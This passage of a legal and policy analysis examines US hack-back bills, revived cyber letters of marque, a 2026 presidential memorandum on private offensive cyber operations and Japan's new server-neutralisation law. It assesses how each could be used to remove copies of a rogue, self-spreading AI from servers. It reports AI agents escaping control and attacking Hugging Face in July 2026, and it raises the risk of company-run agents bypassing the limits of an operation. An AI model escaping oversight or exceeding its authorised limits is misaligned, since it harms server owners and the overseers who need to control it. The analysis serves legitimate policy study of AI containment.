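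An open channel could also let the AI misdirect the volunteers. In 2022, a Twitter account called ITarmyUA gained about 45,600 followers, and many people believed it was official, though it had no connection to the IT Army. A capable AI could run a similar account, or suggest targets in an open chat, and send thousands of people to attack a hospital or the servers investigators were using. Vetting volunteers and keeping the list private would reduce this risk, but a government could not then recruit a huge crowd in a few days.

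Flooding would not be a good method even with an accurate list of targets. A flood might isolate a server for a while, but a self-sufficient copy of the AI would keep running on it. The traffic could also lock out an engineer trying to log in and delete the copy. Volunteers would have to keep the flood going until someone removed the AI, and the Ukrainian evidence suggests that many would lose interest within weeks.

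The law of war would not help the volunteers either. ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) explains that this law binds civilians only when their acts take place in the context of an armed conflict and are associated with that conflict. A rogue AI that no state or armed group was using would not normally create an armed conflict. The tests for direct participation would then not apply, because there would be no enemy party whose military operations a volunteer could harm. The volunteers would have no wartime permission to attack, and the wartime duties that protect civilians would not bind them. Ordinary criminal law would still apply in full. If a state used the AI as a weapon in a war, the law of war would govern operations against it, but a civilian who joined in would still have no immunity.

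Volunteers could follow some of the eight rules anyway. The second would rule out a self-spreading program like Welchia, and under the third, someone inside an unfamiliar system would have to stop before deleting anything. Following these rules would not make the entry lawful. A large group could more safely look for public signs of the AI and report suspicious servers privately to the companies that run them. Someone would first need to remove duplicates and false alarms, since the companies could easily miss the few important messages among tens of thousands.

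## American bills to legalise hacking back, 2017 to 2026

The IT Army's foreign volunteers had no protection from the criminal law of the countries they lived in. Several members of the US Congress have tried to give American hackers such protection. A 2017 bill would have let the victim of an intrusion follow it back to the attacker's computer. Bills from 2025 and 2026 would revive the letter of marque, a government commission that lets a private party act against a named class of foreign targets. Congress has passed none of these bills.

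### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

In October 2017 Tom Graves, a Republican from Georgia, and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have changed the CFAA in two ways.

One change concerned beacons, which are programs a company hides among its files to report their location if a thief copies them. The CFAA would not have applied to a beacon unless it destroyed data, impaired the essential functions of the attacker's computer or deliberately opened a way into it. An AI developer could have put a beacon among its model files to learn where a stolen copy had gone.

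The other change would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defence to criminal charges if they entered the attacker's computer without permission. They would have had to be gathering information in order to identify the attacker for the authorities, disrupt the continuing intrusion, or study the attacker's methods. The bill does not make clear how much disruption it would have allowed. It covers access "to gather information in order to" disrupt, which a cautious lawyer might have read as permission only to gather information.

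The defence would not have covered a victim who:

- deliberately destroyed or disabled information on someone else's computer, unless the information belonged to the victim;
- recklessly caused physical injury or serious financial loss;
- created a threat to public health or safety;
- deliberately gained remote access to an intermediary's computer, meaning one that the attacker had used but did not own or mainly control;
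- deliberately caused a lasting and costly disruption to someone's internet connection;
- affected certain government computers, such as those used for national defence.

The rule on intermediaries would have mattered most in the July 2026 attack. As the victim, Hugging Face could have used the defence, but not for entering the Modal customer's hijacked application to trace the attack further.

Before acting, a victim had to notify a cyber task force led by the FBI and wait for an acknowledgement. The notice had to name the target and explain how the victim would preserve evidence and avoid damaging intermediaries' computers. The FBI had to confirm receipt but did not have to approve the plan, and the bill set no deadline for its reply. Victims could also ask the FBI to review a plan in advance under a two-year pilot. The defence would also have expired after two years, and it did not stop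 an American target from suing. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Chairman of House financial services panel unveils revised draft cyber active-defense bill*, Graves had added the reporting duty and the expiry date to a draft after feedback from industry and policy analysts.

The bill would have helped a volunteer hunting a rogue AI only if the AI had broken into the volunteer's own computer. Even a victim would not normally have been allowed to delete the AI. A developer could have argued that its stolen weights still belonged to it, but the defence covered entry to gather information, not deletion.

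### Why it stalled

Graves introduced an almost identical bill, the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), in June 2019. ProPublica's tracking page for the bill, *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*, lists 18 cosponsors from both parties. The last action listed there is the bill's referral to a subcommittee two weeks after its introduction.

Part of the reason was procedural. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, where none of its supporters sat, as Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019) pointed out. The bill was also too broad, according to Uren's *America Wants to Hack the Planet* (2025). Almost any American company that suffered an attack could have used it against almost any attacker, from petty criminals to foreign intelligence services. Uren argues that this made it impossible to deal with the risks of hitting the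 wrong party, provoking a foreign state or interfering with an official operation.

### Letters of marque, old and new

The clause of the US Constitution that gives Congress the power to declare war also lets it "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal". The Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025) traces these documents to the Middle Ages, when European monarchs let people wronged by foreigners take compensation by force. A letter of marque allowed the holder to cross the border, and a letter of reprisal allowed the holder to seize the compensation. Most people needed both, so governments combined them.

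Countries with small navies later used letters of marque to recruit private ships. The letter distinguished the ship's owner, called a privateer, from a pirate. The privateer paid for the voyage, captured enemy merchant ships and kept much of the money from their sale. Privateers could also earn bounties for acts that might bring in no cargo, such as sinking a more heavily armed ship.

Congress normally passed a law that let the president issue letters of marque on certain conditions. According to Aspen Digital, the Continental Congress in 1776 required a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for larger ships. The Constitution forbids states to issue these letters, so Michigan and Ohio could not use them to send their cyber volunteers to attack foreign servers.

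The United States last issued letters of marque in 1815, and Congress last authorised them during the Civil War. The 1856 Declaration of Paris banned privateering. The United States never ratified it but has kept to the ban, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Marque and Reprisal*.

The *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives by David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, would bring back letters of marque. Scam farms are compounds, often staffed by forced labour, that run internet fraud on an industrial scale. The bill would let the president commission private parties to use "all means reasonably necessary" to seize people and property outside the United States. The targets could be any individual or foreign government that the president judged to be part of a cybercrime enterprise and responsible for an act of aggression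 against the United States.

The bill would require each holder to post a bond but not to keep records, and it does not protect owners of hijacked machines. Uren describes it as "a license to hack anything from anyone the president thinks is a crook" and notes that it leaves open whether victims or privateers would keep the recovered money. The bill also covers only seizure, so a privateer who deleted a rogue AI would need to argue that deletion counts as seizure. The FBI persuaded a court of this for its deletion of PlugX.

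### The Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act

The July 2026 bill is more detailed. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* in the Senate as S. 5000, and Tim Burchett, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced the House version, H.R. 9697, the same day.

A letter would allow operations against a "designated cyberthreat". The bill defines this as a "foreign individual, group, or entity" that appears in a public registry and that the president has identified as responsible for, or a sponsor of, cyberattacks against Americans or assets they own or control. The holder could disrupt, degrade or seize the threat's assets, property and infrastructure, but only outside the United States. The bill expressly allows malware and other offensive tools, to the extent necessary.

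Its other terms are:

- **Bonds.** The president must require a bond and sets the amount. A holder who breaks the terms of the letter loses some or all of it.
- **Americans.** A holder may not knowingly conduct operations against a US citizen or entity.
- **Logs.** A holder must keep a record of all activities and seized assets for at least five years.
- **Bounties.** The president may take up to 15% of what each holder recovers to fund bounties for holders. Someone without a letter can earn up to 5% of the recovered assets for information that led to the recovery.
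- **Immunity.** Nobody may sue a holder in any court for an act that the letter expressly authorises.

The money left over goes to the existing federal Crime Victims Fund. The bill doesn't say clearly how much the privateer keeps. Sen. Mike Lee describes the arrangement as "splitting the profits with the federal government" in his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), but one of the bill's stated purposes is to help return stolen funds to victims.

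The Graves bill excused victims from prosecution but left them open to civil suits, whereas Lee's bill blocks civil suits but contains no explicit exception to the CFAA's criminal offences. A holder would argue that the access is authorised because a federal law allows the use of malware. That argument would probably succeed in an American court, but a court in the server's country would not have to accept it.

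### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Introduced | Lead sponsor | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, H.R. 4036 | October 2017 | Graves | Lapsed without action |
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, H.R. 3270 | June 2019 | Graves | Lapsed in a House subcommittee |
| Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, H.R. 4988 | August 2025 | Schweikert | Still in committee in August 2026 |
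| Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, S. 5000 and H.R. 9697 | July 2026 | Lee; Burchett | Senate bill sent to the Foreign Relations Committee |

*Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) describes Lee's bill as "going nowhere" by the time the White House set up its own programme in August without Congress. Uren had called Schweikert's bill a "messaging bill", meaning one that makes a political point and has little chance of passing. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

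A narrower proposal may have better prospects because it is part of the Senate's annual defence bill. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) describes a pilot in which contractors would break into foreign systems and keep access to them under the direction of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. They could not disrupt or destroy anything. A contractor could therefore break into a server running a rogue AI, but the military would have to delete the AI.

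The defence bill had not passed by 2 November, when industry groups were asking Congress to use it to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a stopgap extends that law's liability protections only until 11 December. Companies that warn one another about a rogue AI could therefore lose some legal protection before Congress creates any new power to act.

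### Police capacity, speed and deterrence

Supporters of these bills argue that the police cannot keep up. Graves's bills noted that the Justice Department prosecuted only 153 computer-fraud cases in 2015 and 165 in 2017. *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), from Rep. David Schweikert's office, cites more than 859,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024 and $16 billion in losses. The comparison is rough, because many complaints concern fraud that involves no hacking and one gang can produce thousands of them. But the authorities do seem short of capacity. Joshua Stiefel, who co-chairs a commission on building American cyber forces, told Uren that Cyber Command's "plate was pretty full with nation state stuff".

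In an essay for Aspen Digital, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, accepts that the early United States used privateers because its navy was too small, but points out that the lasting solution was to build a navy. Lynch wants Congress to fund a larger government cyber force and more takedowns with warrants and allied help. That seems the better long-term answer, but a larger force would take years to build. In the meantime, companies can help with official operations, as CrowdStrike did against Sality, without a licence to run their own.

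The second argument for private action is speed. According to Lee's bill, criminals can steal, launder and cash out money within hours. A company already watching its attacker could move faster than an agency that has yet to open a case. However, gaining access to a target can take months or years, according to Breaking Defense, and a privateer could not lawfully start until the president had listed the target and issued a letter. The bill would save the most time against groups already on the list, and a newly escaped AI would not be on it.

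Supporters also expect private hacking to deter attackers. Colon (2020), in *Rebooting Letters of Marque for Private Sector, Active Cyber Defense*, argues that attacks on American companies will keep increasing until the government lets those companies make hacking less worthwhile for the attackers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* adds that privateers could seize money from criminals in countries that are unlikely to extradite them, and that paying the privateers from the proceeds would cost the public less. The threat might deter a gang with money to lose, but it would work less well against attackers who use hijacked machines, because the damage falls mostly on the machines' owners. There is little reason to expect the loss of one copy to deter a rogue AI, although it might deter a person thinking of hosting one.

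### Mistaken targets and hijacked machines

Opponents worry most about attribution, or establishing who is behind an attack. Lynch argues that private retaliation "collapses on attribution". The Graves bill's introductory findings stated that only qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution should act, but the bill did not make this a condition of the defence.

The newer bills partly address this objection by having the president choose the targets. Uren thinks the government could draw up a workable list if it limited private hacking to scam compounds. A privateer still has to work out which servers belong to the listed groups. In July 2026 Hugging Face had full access to its own logs and still could not tell who was attacking it.

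Lee's bill protects the owners of hijacked machines less than Graves's did. It has no rule protecting intermediaries, and its definition of a cyber operation covers systems "belonging or affiliated with" a designated threat. A privateer could claim that a hospital server under a gang's control is affiliated with the gang.

A privateer loses the bond only for breaking the terms of the letter, and the bill does not direct the money to anyone the operation has injured. If the letter expressly authorised the act, the hospital could not sue the privateer either. The bond may give privateers a reason to be careful, but careful operations can still cause such harm, as Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains showed.

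### Retaliation and spoiled investigations

People have long feared that private attacks will provoke foreign states. In *Barron v. Baltimore*, an early Supreme Court case, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that granting letters of marque "would lead directly to war". Lynch argues that American privateers would give adversaries licence to keep using their own private hackers. SecDev's *Outsourcing Cyber War* points out that Russia's nuclear doctrine lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a possible trigger for a nuclear response.

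If a private company hacks someone, a counter-attack on the company or the arrest of one of its employees abroad is much more plausible than a nuclear response, which seems very unlikely. Gary Brown, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, told Breaking Defense that contractors who run operations from their own equipment could become legitimate military targets.

Kurt Sanger, another former Cyber Command lawyer, is less worried and compares secret access to a minor trespass. His comparison is a reasonable defence of the Senate's pilot, which allows only access, but not of Lee's bill, which would let privateers destroy systems. Limiting the targets to criminals would reduce the risk, but Schweikert's bill expressly includes foreign governments as targets, and the word "entity" in Lee's bill could include them too.

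Privateers would also break the law of the country they hacked into. The Heritage Foundation's *How Congress Can Help Protect U.S. Companies From Cyber Attack* supports the Graves bill but concedes that foreign law is a major obstacle, and suggests that the United States start by talking to its allies. Those talks would be essential in dealing with a rogue AI, because copies could easily end up in friendly countries whose police would rather handle the servers themselves.

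Private operations can also disrupt other defenders' work. Karpf's *Section 1604* describes how Microsoft obtained a court order in June 2013 and seized about 4,000 internet addresses to disable the Citadel botnet. The seizure also captured some 300 servers that a Swiss researcher, Roman Hüssy, was running to help others defend against Citadel. To prevent this, Hüssy had built a private registry of addresses that defenders were using, but nobody was obliged to check it, and Microsoft did not.

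The usual answer is deconfliction, checking that one operation does not spoil another against the same target. The Graves bill would have given the FBI some warning through its notices. The Senate's pilot goes further. A cleared government employee or member of the armed forces would have to be present throughout, and the Pentagon would have to report each operation to Congress within 48 hours of its start. Lee's bill requires only a log, and imposes no duty to hand it over or to warn anyone. The president could add such a duty to each letter, but might not.

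Some critics object to the whole idea because they believe only the state should use force. Karpf replies that companies have been disabling other people's infrastructure under civil court orders for 15 years, with less reporting than the Senate's pilot would require. The point about reporting is fair, but a judge has to approve each of those court orders, and no judge would review a letter of marque under Lee's bill before an operation began.

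### Could a letter of marque cover a rogue AI?

The president would first have to designate the AI as a "foreign individual, group, or entity". An AI is almost certainly not an individual. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor because "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being. Lee's bill doesn't define "entity", but in American statutes the word normally refers to an organisation. Several copies of a program working together might count as a "group", unless a group has to consist of people or organisations.

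The bill also gives no test for whether software is foreign, which could depend on where the developer is based, where the copies run or who operates them. A president could designate the AI anyway, and a court might be reluctant to interfere. But the privateer would be taking a serious risk, because the immunity might fail if a court later ruled the letter invalid.

The bill works better when there is a foreign person or organisation to designate. If a criminal gang abroad stole a model and used it to rob Americans, the president could designate the gang, and a privateer could then attack the servers where the gang ran the model. A foreign company that knowingly hosted a rogue AI might count as a "sponsor" of its attacks, but probably not if the AI had only copied itself and not yet attacked any Americans.

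If an American model escaped through its developer's mistake, the party most clearly responsible for its attacks would be a US company, which the president could not designate. The bill would therefore not have covered OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If foreigners had stolen the model, deleting a copy might destroy the American developer's property. A privateer would be wise to get the developer's written consent, in case a court decided that the operation was "against" a US entity.

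The same restriction could protect many servers abroad. If a copy of the AI were running in an American cloud company's data centre in Ireland, an attack on the server could still be an attack on a US entity. The privateer would have to ask the company to remove the AI, which anyone can do without a letter of marque.

The payment system is poorly suited to a rogue AI, because deleting a copy recovers no money. The AI might hold some cryptocurrency, but that could encourage privateers to pursue the copies with money instead of the most dangerous ones. The reward for information is a share of the recovered assets, so a volunteer who reported a server would be entitled to nothing if there were no assets to recover.

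The president could avoid this problem by paying bounties. The bill does not require the money for a bounty to come from the same target, so funds taken from ransomware gangs could pay for deleting an AI, much as privateers once earned bounties for sinking warships. If privateers recovered $10 million from criminals, the president could spend $1.5 million of it on bounties of $20,000 for each of 75 deleted copies. Someone would have to check that each copy had existed and was gone, and a fixed price per copy would reward privateers for letting a copy spread before they deleted it.

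## The 2026 presidential memorandum on private cyber operations

On 12 August 2026, with Lee's bill stuck in the Senate, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that created another way for American companies to hack foreign criminals. It directs the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to set up a programme in which vetted companies take part in operations on the government's behalf. A company needs written approval for each operation, whereas the holder of a letter of marque could choose when and how to attack. Individual volunteers cannot join.

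The memorandum grew out of two documents that the White House published on 6 March. One was a five-page national cyber strategy, which promised companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks" but did not authorise them to hack anyone (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said soon afterwards that he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop. The other was Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (White House, 2026), which called for a plan to dismantle the foreign gangs behind scam centres and cybercrime, with help from companies "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy*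 (2026) listed questions that the strategy left open, including how the government would vet companies, who would approve targets and how companies would be protected from liability. The August memorandum deals with vetting and targets in some detail, but hardly mentions liability.

### One operation from contract to shutdown

Suppose a ransomware gang abroad has locked the records of a chain of clinics in Ohio, and a small security company in Virginia has traced the servers the gang uses to send commands. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets the rules for what happens next.

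The company first has to join the programme, which is open only to private US companies. To do so, it must meet minimum standards for technical skill, past performance in cyber operations, secure premises and staff vetting, and sign a contract with one of the two departments. The department may also require a bond or escrow deposit of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. The memorandum says the programme should suit small, agile companies as well as large ones, but a bond of that size would be much harder for small companies to provide.

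The clinics can make a commercial agreement to give the company information about the attack, and the company must disclose that agreement to the National Coordination Center, the federal body that runs the programme. State and local agencies can also point out threats. These arrangements don't suit a volunteer researcher well, because the memorandum refers to information that private entities collect "in the course of" their normal business. The volunteer could still report a server to a state agency, which could pass the report on.

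The company then proposes one of two kinds of operation, using a standard template:

- A cyber surveillance operation enters a system without its owner's permission to collect information, and is meant to stay undetected. It can include temporary disruption needed to get in.
- A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys a system or the information on it.

Wiping the gang's command servers would be an effects operation. Officials would check that the target was a foreign criminal group and that the operation did not interfere with the work of other law-enforcement agencies, the intelligence agencies, or the State, Treasury and War Departments. If an operation is directed at an American or raises a constitutional or international-law issue, the Justice Department must review it, and any necessary authorisation, "judicial or otherwise", must come before approval. A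 classified annex contains further rules for these checks.

Two executive directors, one from each department, must coordinate, review the proposal and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. If wiping a server would also shut down a hospital's life-support equipment, they would have to refuse. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), treats this as a complete ban. Cooper and Chertoff, in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026), think it is unclear whether someone more senior could approve such an operation. Their reading is closer to the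 text, which limits only what the two directors may approve.

It is also unclear whether companies or federal staff would carry out the operations. The directors can approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests to Mayer Brown that companies might only build tools, propose targets and support federal staff. But the memorandum also defines participating companies as those that "will be authorized to conduct cyber operations". The rest of the text, including the rules on when a company must stop, fits better with companies conducting operations themselves.

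If the Virginia company discovers during an approved operation that one of the servers is in Dallas, it must stop the operation, limit what collected information it keeps, and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, which tells the Justice Department. The same applies if it has unintentionally targeted a US person, or a system that a US person controls in another country. The company must also give notice if it comes to believe that an approved operation may kill or seriously injure someone.

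Devin Lynch, writing for Aspen Digital, objects that the company itself has to notice its mistake, stop, clean up and report it. Lynch argues that an official's signature at the start is not supervision, because a cyber operation can unfold faster than any official can follow. The objection seems right based on the memorandum's text, which, unlike the Senate's proposed pilot, does not require an official to be present throughout each operation. The departments could add such a rule in the operating procedures.

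### The law-enforcement exception

The memorandum cannot change the CFAA, so the programme relies on an exception already in the Act. Under section 1030(f), the Act does not prohibit any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law-enforcement agency, or of a US intelligence agency. The memorandum describes the programme's operations in almost the same words, as part of lawful operations "carried out by Federal law enforcement".

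The company therefore has to act for the government. If the Virginia company hacked the gang to protect its own customers, the hacking would be the company's activity, not an agency's, even if the FBI would gladly have approved it. Cooper and colleagues thought it unlikely that a court would apply the exception to a company operating independently. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* stresses that the memorandum gives businesses no general right to hack back, and that unauthorised hacking outside the programme is still a federal crime.

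No court has decided whether the exception protects a private company that works for an agency. According to Cooper and Chertoff, the question has not come up because agencies have usually carried out takedowns with court authorisation or foreign partners. The government could reasonably argue that the exception does apply, since an agency can only act through people and the exception does not require them to be employees. That argument would be strongest for a contractor that followed detailed orders, and weaker for one that found the target, wrote the plan and ran the operation with little more than the government's approval.

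Lynch sees the bond as evidence that the companies are licensed privateers rather than government agents. He argues that governments command their agents but demand bonds from people they license to act at a distance. Federal contractors often post bonds too, but those guarantee that the government gets what it paid for, whereas this one punishes misconduct. A court would probably care more about who controlled the operation than about the bond, which the departments may not require.

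The words "lawfully authorized" could cause more trouble, because the exception does not itself give an agency permission to hack anything, as Schwarz argued about the FBI's clean-up of Exchange servers. The memorandum refers to the government's "lawful authorities" without identifying them. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that offensive cyber operations normally rest on Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the military, or Title 50, which covers intelligence. The FBI and one office in Homeland Security have Title 50 powers, but neither the Justice Department nor Homeland Security has Title 10 powers. A legal basis for spying on a foreign server should therefore be easier to find than one for destroying it.

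Mayer Brown points out that a participating company's conduct would count as the government's, so constitutional limits on searches could apply to the company's actions.

### Prosecution and lawsuits

Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reads the memorandum as an attempt to give companies immunity from federal prosecution. Cooper and Chertoff are more cautious, writing that no immunity doctrine exists for federal crimes, so the government would have to address the issue in the contract or a side letter. State hacking laws, such as those of New York, California and Virginia, also remain in force. Federal officers have some protection from state prosecution for doing their duty, but it is unclear whether contractors share it.

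Companies may be more worried about civil suits. Criminals often work through other people's machines, so an operation could easily damage an innocent owner's system. Crowell & Moring find nothing in the memorandum that would protect the company if that owner sued. Contractors can sometimes rely on the government's own immunity. But Cooper and Chertoff write that the Supreme Court recently held, in a case about the contractor Fluor, that contractors cannot rely on it for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise.

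The usual advice is to get the government's instructions in writing. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) advises companies to obtain explicit instructions for every aspect of an operation, so that they can show the government directed each step. This is sensible, but detailed instructions take time to write, and a company that has to improvise when something goes wrong may lose its legal protection.

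CSIS proposes that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection and reconsider it after a year. This would probably persuade more companies to join, but the owner of a wrongly wiped server could no longer sue the company, and the memorandum creates no right to claim against the government.

Even an act of Congress would not bind a foreign court. An American engineer who wiped a server in Frankfurt could be charged in Germany, and one who wiped a server in London could be charged under the UK's Computer Misuse Act. Mayer Brown expects the government to write non-public procedures on foreign sovereignty, and the State Department's role in the checks might prevent some conflicts. The host country's agreement would be a better safeguard, but the memorandum does not expressly require it.

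### Retaliation and the companies likely to join

When American authorities disrupted Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation based in China, the hackers responded with a denial-of-service attack. Crowell & Moring report that the hackers stopped only when they learned they were attacking the FBI. A small contractor could not expect the same restraint. CSIS says companies also fear violence against their staff, particularly from drug cartels, which the administration also treats as transnational criminal organisations. CSIS recommends that the Justice Department and the FBI prepare plans to protect employees. According to Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers*, retaliation could also hit companies outside the programme.

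Crowell & Moring warns that if a successful operation led to a prosecution, the defendant's lawyers might be able to demand details of the company's hacking tools, and its employees might have to testify in open court.

In October, Bailey argued in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives at companies able to act at scale were unlikely to take on such ill-defined risks. Cooper and Chertoff similarly expect most participants to be defence contractors and small specialist hacking companies. Large cloud companies might therefore stay out, although they would see many of the servers a rogue AI used. Their absence may not matter much, since they need no special programme to remove an AI from their own machines.

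Uren, who was scathing about Schweikert's bill, calls the memorandum "surprisingly measured" in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* (2026) and says it addresses a real problem. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crime in 2025. Approving each operation separately also deals with Uren's complaint that the Graves bill was too broad.

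### Progress by December 2026

The directors had until 11 October to agree on operating procedures, and they can approve only operations that comply with them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 15 October, in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay or protect companies.

Cooper and Chertoff note that federal law generally prevents agencies from accepting free work, but the memorandum provides no new money for payment.

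The first status report is due by 8 February 2027 and will go to the president's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported on 23 November that Clayton would run the director's office temporarily while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation.

The government does not appear to have announced any operation under the programme by early December. It could have run one in secret, but the slow start suggests that the programme would have been little use against a rogue AI that appeared in 2026.

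### An escaped American model on foreign servers

The memorandum allows operations only against a "foreign group" whose "cyber-enabled crime" is aimed at Americans, their government or US interests. It does not define "foreign", "group" or "cyber-enabled crime". It is therefore unclear whether the memorandum would cover copies of a model that an American developer has lost control of, if they were running on hijacked university servers in Brazil and Poland with nobody directing them.

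The directors would probably have to reject a proposal to attack the servers hosting the copies. Although the copies are abroad, the model is American, and several running programs are not a group in the ordinary sense. Lee's bill has the same difficulty. Identifying who was committing a crime would also be hard, since an AI cannot be a defendant and the developer may not have intended anything unlawful. For the same reasons, the programme would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

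Baldoni (2026) points out in *Fighting AI with AI* that investigators have to determine whether someone ordered an AI's harmful behaviour or it resulted from unexpected autonomous action, a malfunction or a hijacking. Under the memorandum, whether a company may act at all could depend on the answer. But investigators might need weeks to find out, and copies of the AI could spread in the meantime.

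A president could solve part of this problem without waiting for Congress by amending the memorandum to cover rogue AI. The new operations would still have to fit the CFAA's exception. Stopping an AI that was breaking into American computers could plausibly count as "protective" activity. But the government would also need a legal basis for entering the servers, and Brazilian and Polish law would still apply. The memorandum leaves agencies' existing powers intact, so if the FBI had the authority to act against a rogue AI itself, it could hire a company to help without using the programme.

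Speed would still be a problem against agents as fast as those in July, because the directors must approve every proposal in writing. The memorandum does not make clear whether one proposal could cover hundreds of servers, including ones investigators had not yet found.

Companies might use their own AI agents to keep up. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypassed an operation's limits would be acting outside government supervision, which could expose the company to serious liability.

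### A criminal gang running an AI

The memorandum works much better if a foreign gang controls the AI. Suppose a gang in Southeast Asia steals a model from an American developer and uses it to break into bank accounts in the United States. The gang is a foreign group, and stealing the model is already a crime against a US person. The developer could tell a participating company what it knows about the theft. After approval, the company could carry out a surveillance operation to find the servers and then an effects operation to destroy the model's weights.

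The gang might not qualify if it used an open-weight model and robbed only Europeans. Officials could try to argue that it was harming "United States interests", a phrase the memorandum does not define.

Gangs with ties to a foreign government are a harder case. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*, reports that criminal hackers in Russia are difficult to distinguish from the state. CSIS describes groups associated with a state as off limits and warns that sorting them from ordinary criminals could take months. The memorandum itself is more permissive. It excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary. This assumption should save time, but it makes companies more likely to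 attack a group that a foreign government secretly supports.

The gang may not own the servers either. *Is this hack-back or cyber letters-of-marque?*, a post on the security blog cybersect, raises the question of whether a company could hack an innocent data centre that hosts a criminal's computers. The memorandum requires that operations target only criminal groups, but its definition of a surveillance operation covers entry without permission from a system's "owner or operator", whoever that is. Officials could read this either way, and their reading might determine whether the programme covered a rogue AI on rented and hijacked servers or only on machines that belonged to the gang.

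If the AI later escaped from the gang, the gang would still be a valid target because of its crimes, but copies of the AI that the gang no longer controlled might not be.

### A copy on an American cloud

A copy of the rogue AI in a US data centre would normally be off limits, even if a foreign gang had rented the server. A participating company that reached it by accident would have to stop. The directors might be able to approve a planned operation there with the necessary authorisation, such as a warrant, but asking the cloud company to suspend the account would usually be simpler.

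The same is true of many servers abroad, because the stop rule also covers systems controlled by a US person, which includes any company incorporated in the United States. As under Lee's bill, the hackers would normally have to leave alone a copy of the AI in an American company's data centre in Ireland. An Irish subsidiary might not count as a US person, but its American parent could still control the system.

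Baldoni proposes a similar division for AI emergencies in general. Governments would decide in advance when a hosting company may take narrow, reversible steps on its own systems, such as revoking an AI agent's access or suspending it. Anyone entering an adversary's or another country's systems would need government authorisation. Under this approach, the American cloud company could suspend the copy in Ireland within minutes, while the government was still deciding what to do about the copies in Brazil and Poland.

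## Japan's law on neutralising hostile servers, and the rules for servers abroad

Since 1 October 2026, Japan's police and its military, the Self-Defense Forces, have had the power to break into a server that attackers are using and disable the harmful software on it, even if the server is abroad. Only state officers may do this under Japan's law, whereas the American memorandum depends on vetted companies. The police power doesn't require the target to belong to a foreign group, so it could cover a rogue AI that nobody directs.

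Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the two laws behind this policy of "active cyber defence" on 16 May 2025. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a report by an American security company, describes how they take effect in stages:

- On 1 April 2026 the government set up an independent oversight commission.
- On 1 October 2026 the powers to enter and neutralise servers began, along with new reporting duties for companies.
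- By 23 November 2027 the government will be able to collect communications data to detect attacks.

For about a year, then, the police can act against hostile servers but lack the data collection that lawmakers intended for finding them.

### Who may enter a server, and when

Act No. 43 of 2025 lets the head of the National Police Agency designate officers with the necessary knowledge and skill. According to the official outline of the bill, such an officer may act only after finding communications that someone is using, or appears to be using, for wrongful acts such as harming cyber security. There must also be an urgent need to act because doing nothing could cause serious harm to people's lives, bodies or property.

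The officer can then order the server's administrator to deal with the problem, or deal with it directly over the network. In *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), a guide to the law, the Japanese software blogger Jxck compares this to the police's existing powers to disarm someone waving a knife or to enter a house after hearing a scream, neither of which requires a warrant.

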